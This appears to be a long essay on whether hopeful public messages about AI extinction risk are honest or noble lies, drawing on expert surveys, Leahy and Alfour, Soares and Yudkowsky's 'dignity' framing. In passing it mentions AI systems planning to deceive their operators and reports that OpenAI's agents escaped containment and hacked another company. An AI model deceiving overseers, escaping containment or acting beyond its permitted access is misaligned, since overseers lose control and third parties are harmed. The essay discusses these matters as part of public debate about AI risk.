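# Are hopeful messages about AI risk honest, or noble lies?

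## What the dispute is about and the terms it needs

Many people who work on the risks of advanced AI think it may cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. In public, they often speak hopefully about AI's future. Some do this to recruit people, some to keep their listeners from giving up, and some because they are hopeful. The dispute is about when such a message misrepresents what the speaker believes, and whether a speaker can choose what to stress for the sake of her listeners' wellbeing without deceiving them.

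A researcher who privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40% might tell a hall of students, "This is solvable, and you can help solve it."

Some of the students will hear a forecast that people will probably solve this. Others will hear a call to act, which is close to what the law professor Margaret Hu means by hope. In *Hope in the Age of AI*, she describes it as "a choice to work together and work well" that starts with an honest look at the threat. A student who has slept badly since the last round of headlines may hear comfort.

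How we judge the sentence's honesty depends on which of these she conveys. If it is a forecast, we can compare it with her 40%. If it is a call to act, the question is whether a student's work can change anything. If it is comfort, it contains hardly any claim, but people are usually comforted by coming to believe something, such as that the danger is smaller than they feared, and that belief can be false.

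Even as a forecast, the sentence is hard to assess. Her 40% chance of catastrophe leaves 60% for no catastrophe, so she does think the better outcome is more likely. But part of that 60% may come from futures where AI progress stalls or the problem turns out to be easy, and where nobody in the hall solved anything. Her odds that people "solve it" may therefore be well under 60%. A student who hears an expert call the problem solvable could easily put the odds at 95%.

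She also can't assume that the students arrive calm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, the median answer for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was already in the 40–60% band. These people had chosen to attend, so students in an ordinary lecture would probably give a lower estimate. But an audience like the one at Harvard might take her bare 40% as mildly good news.

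### Six terms

Hope means wanting an outcome that one thinks is possible but not certain. Optimism means believing that a good outcome is likely. A woman with one lottery ticket can hope to win without believing that she probably will.

Lying means asserting something one believes to be false, usually so that others will believe it. A dealer lies if he knows a car's brakes are failing and tells the buyer they are fine. Misleading means causing a false belief without asserting anything one believes to be false. A driver who has drunk four glasses of wine misleads a policeman if he says he had a glass with dinner. His statement is true, but it implies that he had only one. This is an implicature, which is what a listener reasonably takes a speaker to convey beyond the literal words. Philosophers disagree about whether misleading is any better than lying.

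The phrase "noble lie" comes from Plato's *Republic* and means a falsehood that someone tells a group for its own good. For example, the captain of a sinking ship might tell the passengers that help is an hour away, though nobody has answered his signal, because he thinks they will keep bailing if they believe it.

The researcher lies to her students only if she believes that the problem has no solution or that they cannot help with it. With an estimate of 40%, she very likely believes neither. She could at most be accused of misleading them, and whether she does depends on what students reasonably infer when an expert calls the problem "solvable" without giving her estimate.

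### Why a person can hope at 5%

Philosophers usually start from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) presents as the standard account, that hope combines a desire for an outcome with a belief that the outcome is possible. In J. P. Day's 1969 version, a person hopes for something if she wishes for it and thinks it has some degree of probability, however small. R. S. Downie's 1963 version is slightly stricter because it requires the outcome to be physically possible, which includes improbable outcomes but excludes those that are certain or merely logically possible. Neither version sets a minimum probability, and almost no one since has thought that hope as such needs one.

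Suppose a researcher puts the probability of humanity's survival at 5%. Hope requires her to want survival and to consider it possible but not certain, so she can hope without raising her estimate, just as a patient can hope for a cure he does not expect. On the encyclopedia's analysis, however, optimism requires her to believe that survival is more likely than not, so she would misreport her own view if she claimed to be optimistic.

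Hope goes wrong when wanting an outcome makes a person think it is more likely. Ancient Greek writers often made this complaint, treating hope as a failing of people who knew too little or gave in easily to wishful thinking. But the complaint is about letting desire affect the estimate, and a person can hope for an outcome without doing that.

Moellendorf and Stockdale, whom the encyclopedia cites, disagree. They hold that an outcome must be probable to some degree before it is rational to hope for it. Their view would make the researcher's hope irrational only if the required probability were above 5%, and it is not obvious why it should be. Other philosophers think the standard account leaves something out, since two people can have the same desire and the same odds while one hopes and the other despairs. On their view, hope requires something besides desire and odds, but it does not require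 better odds.

Popular usage often treats hope and optimism as the same thing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A speaker who sees a 5% chance of success and tells a hall of students "I am hopeful" describes her state of mind correctly, but the students may still think she expects success.

### Sincerity and accuracy

Sincerity is saying what one believes, and accuracy is being right. A speaker can have either without the other, but arguments about hopeful messages often confuse the two.

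If two of the researcher's colleagues gave her talk word for word, one could be honest and the other lying. Suppose the first puts the risk at 2% and thinks that this generation of students will solve the problem. If AI destroys civilisation in 2040, he will have been terribly wrong, but he did not lie. The second is privately sure that nobody can solve the problem in the time left, and she says "This is solvable" because her department needs applicants. She is lying even if the problem turns out to be easy, because lying depends on what she believes when she speaks. The students cannot tell the difference, since they hear the same words from both.

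Someone who has never looked at the evidence can be sincere but careless. Listeners may have a grievance against such a speaker too, but for carelessness rather than lying.

In most fields, listeners can check whether a message is accurate by waiting to see what happens or by looking up what experts think. With AI catastrophe, waiting is not much use, and experts disagree widely.

### What the experts say

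AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the views of a standing panel of experts, who were asked in May and June 2026 about a narrower risk, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Geoffrey Hinton,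 the Nobel laureate, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance over the same period above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, in Gothenburg, put the chance of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050 at 60–80%. They were the most pessimistic of 50 Nordic researchers and experts in a newspaper survey that Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises. Others in the survey called the evidence very weak, and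 some thought that too little is known for any estimate. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

The researcher whose estimate is 40% is therefore more worried than at least three quarters of the people who answered the AI Impacts survey, though some respected people give higher estimates. I would not conclude much more than that from these numbers.

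Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to take its survey responded, and the organization thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies.

The word "catastrophe" also covers a wide range of outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines it as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The 272 experts it surveyed gave 18 of 24 risks a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business goes on as usual. Without the definition, that result sounds far worse than anything from AI Impacts. If the researcher ever does tell the students "40%", she will also have to tell them which outcome the number refers to.

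Worried speakers can also be imprecise with numbers. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns against building superintelligent AI, told TVW that the median view among the surveyed researchers is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, so his version is grimmer than the survey result. He was somewhat inaccurate, but there is no reason to doubt his sincerity.

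### Why it matters now

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused AI executives of choosing phrases that sound sensible in the press. "I hear the same people express fear privately," he wrote, as quoted by International Business Times. This is one man's account, but if he is right, some AI executives also sound less worried in public than in private, like the researcher with her private 40% and her public sentence.

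The public is already worried. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026, 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Eleven months earlier, 53% had called it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, in a YouGov survey described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The two polls worded the question differently, so they do not show a trend. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, the share who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 40% in 2024 to 55%, according to Pew Research Center figures in Financial Express' *AI job fears rise among young adults*. Another poll of that age group, reported in August in Talev's *Youth poll* (2026), found suspicion, mistrust and fatalism, of which fatalism matters most for a speaker who wants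 students to do something.

A person can worry about AI, and even tell a pollster that it will probably destroy humanity, without being distressed. In the YouGov survey, 85% of the people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Much of young people's worry is also about other things. TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* points to jobs, and cites a Pew finding that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. In India, Business Standard's *Behind every meme, a worry* lists rent, health, bills and parents among young people's main concerns, and reports that 76% of Gen Z there rate their mental wellbeing as good or extremely good. None of these polls shows how many people are truly distressed by the thought of extinction, so a researcher who softens her message to protect the students is guessing at the size of the harm.

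### Five positions

Advocates of plain speech think she should tell the students what she believes, including the odds, and let them decide how to feel about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urges people to act with dignity, by which he means doing whatever raises humanity's log odds of survival (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of doom), even when survival stays unlikely. Joanna Macy and Chris Johnstone teach active hope, in which a person chooses an outcome and works towards it whatever its odds. Communicators who emphasise efficacy, the belief that a response works and that people can carry it out, would want her to talk mostly about what the students can do. Defenders of the noble lie think she may tell the students something she believes is false if the truth would harm them enough.

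Several of these people could approve of her sentence, for incompatible reasons. They part over questions like these:

- When does a true statement mislead because of what the speaker left out? An advocate of plain speech may think that she owes the students her 40%, and somebody who stresses efficacy may think that she can leave it at home.
- Is "you can help solve it" true of one student among thousands?
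- Can confidence bring about the success it predicts, so that a forecast which starts out too rosy ends up correct?
- Does a scientist owe her listeners a frankness that an advocate or a counsellor does not?
- May she say "solvable" to the students in the afternoon and "40%" to her colleagues at dinner?

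## The case for saying plainly what one believes

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argued bluntly for plain speech about AI and accused much of the AI safety community, their own allies, of lying to the public. Both worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. They had discussed a pause in AI development with researchers, investors and politicians, and had repeatedly heard the same reasoning.

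A man might think it would be great if progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can) simply stopped, but also that no government will stop it. So he backs a milder policy that might pass. If he admitted what he wants, officials would take him less seriously on the milder policy, so he keeps quiet about it and is careful never to say anything false.

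In 2023 the milder policy was often a "responsible scaling policy", in which an AI company promises to hold back more powerful models until its safeguards are good enough. Leahy and Alfour complained that people endorsed these policies far more loudly than they voiced their wish for a stop. Outsiders naturally concluded that the experts saw an acceptable way to carry on.

Leahy and Alfour hold that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the motive and however it feels. They also think it makes it harder for everyone else to be honest. Suppose ten experts who privately want a halt testify at a hearing. Nine ask only for better reporting rules. The tenth asks for the halt and looks like a crank, which convinces the nine that they were right to keep quiet. But their silence created much of the climate of opinion that made them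 cautious.

Their remedy is for people to say publicly what they believe about grave matters, even when honesty seems to raise the odds of doom. They expect anyone who concludes otherwise to have miscalculated, because political manoeuvres have more side effects than people foresee and because juniors copy their seniors. This is a reasonable argument for making honesty a strong default, but it is weaker against someone with good evidence that candour would backfire in a particular case.

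### Whether it is lying

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Leahy and Alfour were trying to win by redefining a word. Most people would say the man above misleads his listeners without lying to them.

In the follow-up *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour explicitly defines a lie as "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This includes omission and misdirection, and a person can lie by accident. He grants that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is, or to strangers who pry into your private life.

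This use of "lying" covers much more than people usually condemn as lying, yet it carries the same reproach. "Misleading" would have been a fairer word, but people who keep quiet are still at fault. If a senator leaves a meeting with experts wrongly believing that they are comfortable with the race to AGI, the experts have misled him about something he needed to know.

The definition also covers silence about trivia. Daniel Filan, in a reply to Leahy and Alfour, gave the example of not mentioning in a brief conversation that he takes iron supplements once a week. People will predictably assume he doesn't take them, but he has done nothing wrong. So an omission is wrong only if it concerns something the listener could reasonably expect to hear.

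The reader on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that someone can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 because $15 might pass. This is dishonest only if she hides or denies her preference for $20 elsewhere. Likewise, a person can think that a perfect society would pause AI and that scaling policies are the best thing to ask of this one. Leahy and Alfour's complaint holds only against those who let people think that scaling policies are all they want.

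It is unclear whether the people Leahy and Alfour accused held the belief they were said to be hiding. The two singled out Paul Christiano, a researcher whose organisation had promoted scaling policies, for the "loudest silence". He answered that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, and he usually added that this would be costly and politically hard. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, roughly estimated that the chance of doom was about 35% and that well-implemented scaling policies, required by a regulator, could bring it below 5%. He doubted that pausing only the training of larger models would help much. Someone with those views can campaign for scaling policies sincerely.

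Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he would press a magic button that halted all AGI progress for 50 years, but he opposed asking governments for a generic pause. He compared it to climate change. In his view, scientists had helped there by saying that the danger was real, and had done harm when people pressed them to endorse shrinking the economy. He stated both his wish and his policy clearly in a few sentences, and there seems to be no reason others could not do the same.

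People who work in government often had mixed feelings about the essay. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ agreed that concealment makes it harder for others to be honest, and she had once said much the same herself. But after moving to Washington she had more sympathy for the people working with government, and the talk of lying and cowardice felt off to her.

### What this means for a hopeful speaker

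Leahy and Alfour were writing about people who hide what they want governments to do. The researcher who tells a hall of students "This is solvable, and you can help solve it" may not be hiding any view about policy. If she thinks the problem is solvable, she is saying so openly, but she is leaving out her 40% estimate.

By Alfour's definition, she lies if this omission predictably leaves the students more wrong about AI or about her. They learn something if they arrive thinking the danger is a film plot and leave thinking it is a serious problem that people are working on, but they are more wrong about her if they leave thinking she puts the risk at 5%. Alfour would not accept the excuse that she had only chosen what to stress. He describes people who tell different listeners different things without feeling that they lie, because "they just put the emphasis on different parts of their beliefs".

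Leaving out the odds also affects other speakers. If every visiting lecturer does it, the first one to say "40%" will sound unhinged. This can happen even if the others said only true things and meant well.

Leahy and Alfour accuse people who soften their views to win influence of "lying for personal gain". Joe Collman, who agreed with most of their essay, pointed out that by this logic anyone who seeks influence for altruistic reasons is out for personal gain. The charge is a bad fit for a researcher who leaves out a number so that nineteen-year-olds can sleep, since she gains even less than someone seeking influence. Her kind motive doesn't settle whether she misleads them, though, and Yudkowsky has argued separately against lying to keep people's spirits up.

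She can also satisfy Leahy and Alfour and keep her hopeful sentence by saying, "I think there is about a 40% chance that this ends in catastrophe. It is solvable, and you can help solve it."

### Soares on courage

Leahy and Alfour ask people to be honest and accept what they lose by it. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people usually lose nothing by being honest.

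MIRI had already made candour its policy. Its *2024 Communications Strategy* explained why it had declined several people's advice to be more diplomatic. Many other groups were taking the pragmatic approach, MIRI said, and many of their employees agreed with it in private but gave a "watered-down version" in public. MIRI also thought that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Finally, it wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it thinks a mild message won't persuade anyone to do that. It accepted that some people would discount its views or stop inviting it. The argument that a large demand needs a blunt message is good, but it applies only to groups that make such demands, and a group that wants a modest law may do well enough with a milder message.

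Soares argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that listeners pick up on shame. A speaker who squirms when she mentions extinction encourages them to treat it as an embarrassing belief, and if they respond coolly, she may wrongly blame the subject. Listeners also notice when a request doesn't match the stated danger. Soares asks why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose a bill about annual reports. And an advocate who talks only about AI-assisted bioweapons this year will have a harder time next year, when she says that humanity is on track to die.

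His test is whether the speaker has said what she believes the core of the situation is and how dire she thinks it is. She can pass it without being rude or trying to frighten people as much as possible. For example, she can tell a senator what she thinks while acknowledging that he is free to disagree.

In the discussion under the essay, Soares gave examples of statements he approves of. One is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death", and another is that the race to superintelligence is ridiculously risky and humanity shouldn't be running it. He even approves of a company head saying that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence and that ideally every AI company would shut down, but that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than others would. Soares says the company head may be acting a bit cowardly, but that it isn't cowardly to say this.

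He disapproves of these, when the speaker thinks the danger is substantial:

- Everyone can agree that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons.
- Even if you think the chance is very small, the consequences are so huge that it deserves attention.
- In some unlikely but extreme cases these companies put civilisation at risk, and they should manage that risk.

All three could be true. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny could honestly say the second. Soares objects to people who think the chance is large but talk as if it were small.

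"This is solvable, and you can help solve it" fails Soares's test because it doesn't name a danger. Some people put the chance of disaster fairly low because they expect humanity to come to its senses. Soares thinks they should still say that humanity is now on course for disaster. If the researcher's 60% depends partly on people like these students changing what happens, she ought to tell them where things are heading otherwise.

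The test can also favour mild speech. One researcher replied that if the risk is 25%, a movement to stop AI could make things worse in many ways, so he could not honestly announce that it "is ridiculous and should stop". Scott Alexander, who reviewed Soares's later book in *Book Review* (2025), describes most people in AI safety, himself included, as uncertain. They see perhaps a 5, 15 or 30 percent chance of catastrophe and look for the least bad next step. He thinks that both they and MIRI honestly believe what they say, and that each side also considers its own message better public relations. If he is right, many of the mild statements that look like cowardice are what their speakers believe.

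### How people responded

Soares's favourite piece of evidence is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI would improve itself into a superintelligence and wipe out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

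The story shows that the guests had misjudged the official, but it doesn't show bluntness persuading anyone, because he already believed in the danger. Soares cannot share the details of such dinners, and he reports that friends suspect officials of saying what their supporters want to hear.

The endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky, are better evidence, partly because Soares explains how they came about. The two wrote to famous people they had no connection to, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few answered. Most people who work in AI declined to comment. So did most elected officials, though some praised the book in private. People they could reach through friends of friends, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, mostly responded well. Soares and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of their attempts, but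 it became disorganized, so there is no overall success rate.

Soares recalls that they approached only seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares quotes Shanahan as "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction". Shanahan admits that this may be a failure of imagination, and he wants prudent steps against the worst case.

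Five out of seven is impressive for a book with that title, but seven people is a small sample, and nobody sent a gentler book to a similar group for comparison. People can also praise a book without agreeing with it. National security professionals hear about disasters throughout their careers, so we can learn little from their calm about how a hall of students would take the same message.

An organiser at PauseAI, a protest group, offered some evidence about the gentler approach in a reply to Soares. The organiser had expected people who joined over other grievances to come to worry about extinction in time. PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group called Artists Against Generative AI, which had 80,000 members, and recruited nobody. Campaigns about copyright did little better. The organiser now wants the group to put extinction first in everything it does. We don't know how the artists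 would have responded to a post about extinction, but in this case milder worries were not an easy way to recruit people.

### Two readings of SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While friends of his were drafting it, he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to make the bill stronger. They did not take the advice. The legislature weakened the bill further before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

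One of the drafters concluded that Soares had been dead wrong. In the drafter's view, the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been watered down a little more. Soares looked at how politicians talked about regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz said it would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares reasoned that nobody talks that way about a measure to prevent extinction, and concluded that the message had never got through.

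We would expect a veto under either story, so the veto isn't evidence for one over the other, as Soares acknowledges. He also finds encouragement easily. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI were getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends took this to mean that Vance was set on a suicidal race, but Soares thought Vance was finally engaging with the real issue.

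A critic in the discussion asked whom a stronger bill would have won over, since it surely wouldn't have been the companies and investors who had lobbied against the weak one. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. If he remembered correctly, he and the drafter disagreed partly about what the bill was for.

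The endorsements were "slightly breaking" the drafter's model of what people in Washington would accept. But the drafter remained unsure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because boldness that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023. The critic thought minds in Washington had changed almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that blunt people had done much of the persuading since.

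### The book's reception

The book came out in September 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book soon reached eighth place in Apple's nonfiction chart and second in Britain. It later became a New York Times bestseller.

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were divided, and the title put some people off. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, called the title hyperbolic and had not planned to read the book. The reviewer in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) was excited to read it and hoped for a clear account of why experts worry, but did not find one. Adam Becker panned the book in *The Atlantic*, but he granted that its authors were earnest and not grifters. "They are just wrong," he wrote. Their plain speech had convinced him that they meant what they said, but sincerity alone cannot show that a claim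 is true.

Six months after publication, it was hard to see much effect on the public. The note to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy podcast with Soares, describes the public as having "moved on" and using AI to plan children's birthday parties.

By that autumn, politicians were speaking publicly. In 2025 Soares had lamented that no member of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Sanders said he would "rather be called an alarmist" than a grandfather asleep at the wheel, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill in the British Parliament. Andrea Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction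 risk. We must ban it* that even Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

The book may not explain why lawmakers woke up to the risk, because a lot had happened in between. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked into another company. Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the developers of superintelligence themselves think it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Miotti, who runs a group that campaigns for a ban and so has every reason to praise blunt messages, says Coxon's warning woke lawmakers up. That account supports candour, since Coxon was saying in public what he believed. It also supports the critic who thought that events matter more than messages, because the same warning from an insider in a quiet year might have had as little effect as the book.

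Some people heard the warning and supported superintelligence anyway. The day before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Donald Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

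## Acting with dignity when success looks unlikely

Three years before he and Soares published their book, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, and would not even try very hard. He posted this on 1 April 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI talk to each other. Since he thought survival was out of reach, he said people should help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

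He was thinking of a researcher who believes the chance of survival is almost nil, and who could work for years, double that chance, and still have it round to 0%. People in this position often do nothing. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary by another LessWrong writer, describes them lying in bed depressed or spending a tech salary on short-term pleasures.

According to the summary, there are three ways out. The researcher could change her psychology so that long odds no longer discourage her, which would be ideal but rarely works. She could change her beliefs and persuade herself that something she can do makes survival likely. Or she could change her goal from survival to raising the odds of survival, which is what Yudkowsky proposes. The trouble with a false belief is that she will infer other false beliefs from it and make bad decisions. A new goal can lead her astray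 too, but it leaves her picture of the world alone. (The summary calls the change of beliefs "hope", though on the philosophers' standard account it is optimism.)

Yudkowsky's example was Chris Olah, who tries to work out what goes on inside neural networks. Yudkowsky expected this research, at best, to let somebody at an AI company warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do, learn that nobody knew, and carry on. He still thought it more dignified for humanity to die after a warning than without anyone having looked.

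When an imaginary questioner asks whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, Yudkowsky tells him not to be ridiculous, because giving up would not improve anyone's odds. He also admits to another motive, which is that his picture of the problem might be wrong somewhere in humanity's favour, and people who had prepared well could then take advantage. But he warns readers not to set their hearts on this.

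### What one bit is worth

Yudkowsky measures dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. A 1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99. The log odds in bits are log₂(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Odds after one more bit | New chance | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 2 to 9,999 | about 0.02% | 0.01 |
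| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | about 2% | 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | about 67% | 17 |
| 60% | 3 to 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 15 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 198 to 1 | about 99.5% | 0.5 |

When the chance of survival is small, doubling the odds nearly doubles the chance. At 50%, doubling the odds raises the chance only to about 67%, whereas doubling the chance would make survival certain.

The graph of survival chance against bits is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Someone at the bottom who measures her work in percentage points sees almost no progress. If she measures it in bits, she gains one each time the odds double. It takes about 6.6 bits to get from 1% to 50%, and the early ones count as much as the late ones.

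But a person who only counts bits could miss how much their value varies. A bit that raises the chance of survival from 50% to 67% saves the world in about one case in six, while a bit that raises it from 0.01% to 0.02% does so in one case in ten thousand. A reader commenting on Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, suggested that a drastic action may be worth a lot of pain if it improves humanity's chances by 2%, but might not be if it improves them by 0.02%.

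Another reader suspected that log odds don't fit expected utility, the standard theory of how to choose under uncertainty. This is right if a person compares options by their average gain in bits. It isn't a problem if she first works out the overall chance of survival under each option, because the option with the highest chance also has the highest log odds. Suppose survival stands at 1%. One project is sure to double the odds, and another has a 10% chance of raising survival to 50% and otherwise does nothing. The sure project looks better in bits because it adds 1 bit, while the gamble adds about 0.66 bits on average. But the overall chance of survival is about 6% with the gamble and only about 2% with the sure project.

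Yudkowsky treats bits as a reason to keep working at all, but he decides how hard to work by how much each bit would raise the chance of survival. He wrote that he had fought hardest when that chance seemed to be around 50%, where each bit raises it most, and had burned himself out to some degree. By 2022 he thought each bit would raise it very little, and he was trying a little less hard.

A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% has little need for dignity points. One more bit, which doubles the odds of survival, would raise the chance of survival from 60% to 75%, so she can see that the work matters without a special unit.

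### Against assuming that the plan will work

Someone with a clever scheme for saving the world may reason that if it fails, everyone dies anyway, so she might as well act as if it will work. She may also argue from expected utility that everything worth having lies in the futures where her scheme succeeds, so she should plan for those.

Yudkowsky thinks this gets wrong what the futures in which people survive look like. He expects that if people survive, it will be because something unexpected went their way and they had kept the resources and clear judgment to use it. Someone who has staked everything on her own scheme is badly placed to use any other piece of luck.

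Yudkowsky also argues that such assumptions accumulate. Suppose someone gives AI companies a 20% chance of heeding warnings, but assumes they will because otherwise all is lost. When a rival country joins the race, she assumes it will sign a treaty, which also has a 20% chance. She then assumes that a training method will keep working on much more powerful systems, again at 20%. If the three are independent, she is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%, and two more such assumptions would reduce it to about 0.03%. Yudkowsky says that if expected utility ever justified such an assumption, it would justify exactly one in a lifetime, and that people who make them usually don't keep count.

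Multiplying the probabilities gives too low a result when the assumptions tend to hold together. A government that signs a treaty will probably also make its companies listen to warnings, so adding the second assumption lowers the odds by less than the 20% figure implies. But each assumption still makes the situation she is planning for less likely.

Yudkowsky adds that plans in a new and complicated field do much worse than they seem likely to, so a plan that at first seems to have a 40% chance of working really has a 0% chance. He compares alignment to building rocket prototypes and to computer security, where things fail in ways nobody foresaw. Those comparisons support lowering the estimate a lot, but lowering it to 0% is the weakest part of his argument. If every such plan had no chance, hardly any research would be worth starting, including research he considers dignified.

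Ladish agrees that people shouldn't count on unlikely things because they are comforting to believe. But any plan that saves humanity will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks people can legitimately work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. An engineer can build better tools for detecting deception in AI systems while thinking that managers will most likely ignore the results. She goes wrong only if, to avoid concluding that her work is pointless, she starts to believe that the managers will listen.

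A speaker can make the same mistake. The researcher is reporting a belief if she tells her students "This is solvable" because she has looked at the problem and thinks so. But if she says it because there would otherwise be no point in coming to work, she is passing on a comfortable assumption to students who don't know how she arrived at it.

### Is the framing honest?

A goal is neither true nor false, so a person who adopts dignity as her goal hasn't lied to herself. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (Ruby Bloom, 2025) gives perhaps the best defence of this approach. Bloom recalls a tweet or Facebook thread in which Yudkowsky claimed that most people cannot work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. If so, someone who says "3%" and still works as hard as she can may believe in her gut that the chance is much higher. She wouldn't need to fool herself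 if she found a project with a 70% chance of earning one dignity point. Bloom offers this argument tentatively.

The word "dignity" is more of a problem. Ladish searched for the phrase "dying with dignity" and found articles about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. Yudkowsky means nearly the opposite, but his post defines the word only after a long passage about how humanity will die. One reader replied that the goal amounted to giving up, a misreading that Yudkowsky's choice of words made easy.

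His zeros are also misleading, because at a literal 0% chance of survival the log odds are minus infinity, and adding any finite number of bits would not change that. So his measure makes sense only if survival is possible, though he opens by calling survival unattainable.

At the end, an imaginary reader notices the date and asks whether the whole thing is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" and says that it is really a preview of what he might have to say if matters ever became that desperate. The reader is relieved. Yudkowsky then tells him that only he can decide which mental world to live in, and that the way to decide is to work out what is true and let nothing else count. The reader still wants somebody to tell him, so Yudkowsky mentions the very serious people who think AGI is thirty years away, and says that those who find this persuasive will probably be happier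 and less disruptive living in that world.

He had just explained that plain talk about doom might drive some people to do something foolish, and that he wanted such an ending to leave them an easy way to retreat.

Many readers couldn't tell how much of Yudkowsky's post he meant. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, posted a clarification, which he said Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed. Bensinger wrote that, as far as he knew, only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes, and the rest honestly stated Yudkowsky's views, although phrases such as "0% probability" were not strictly literal. He also denied that the post was a preview of something Yudkowsky might need to say later.

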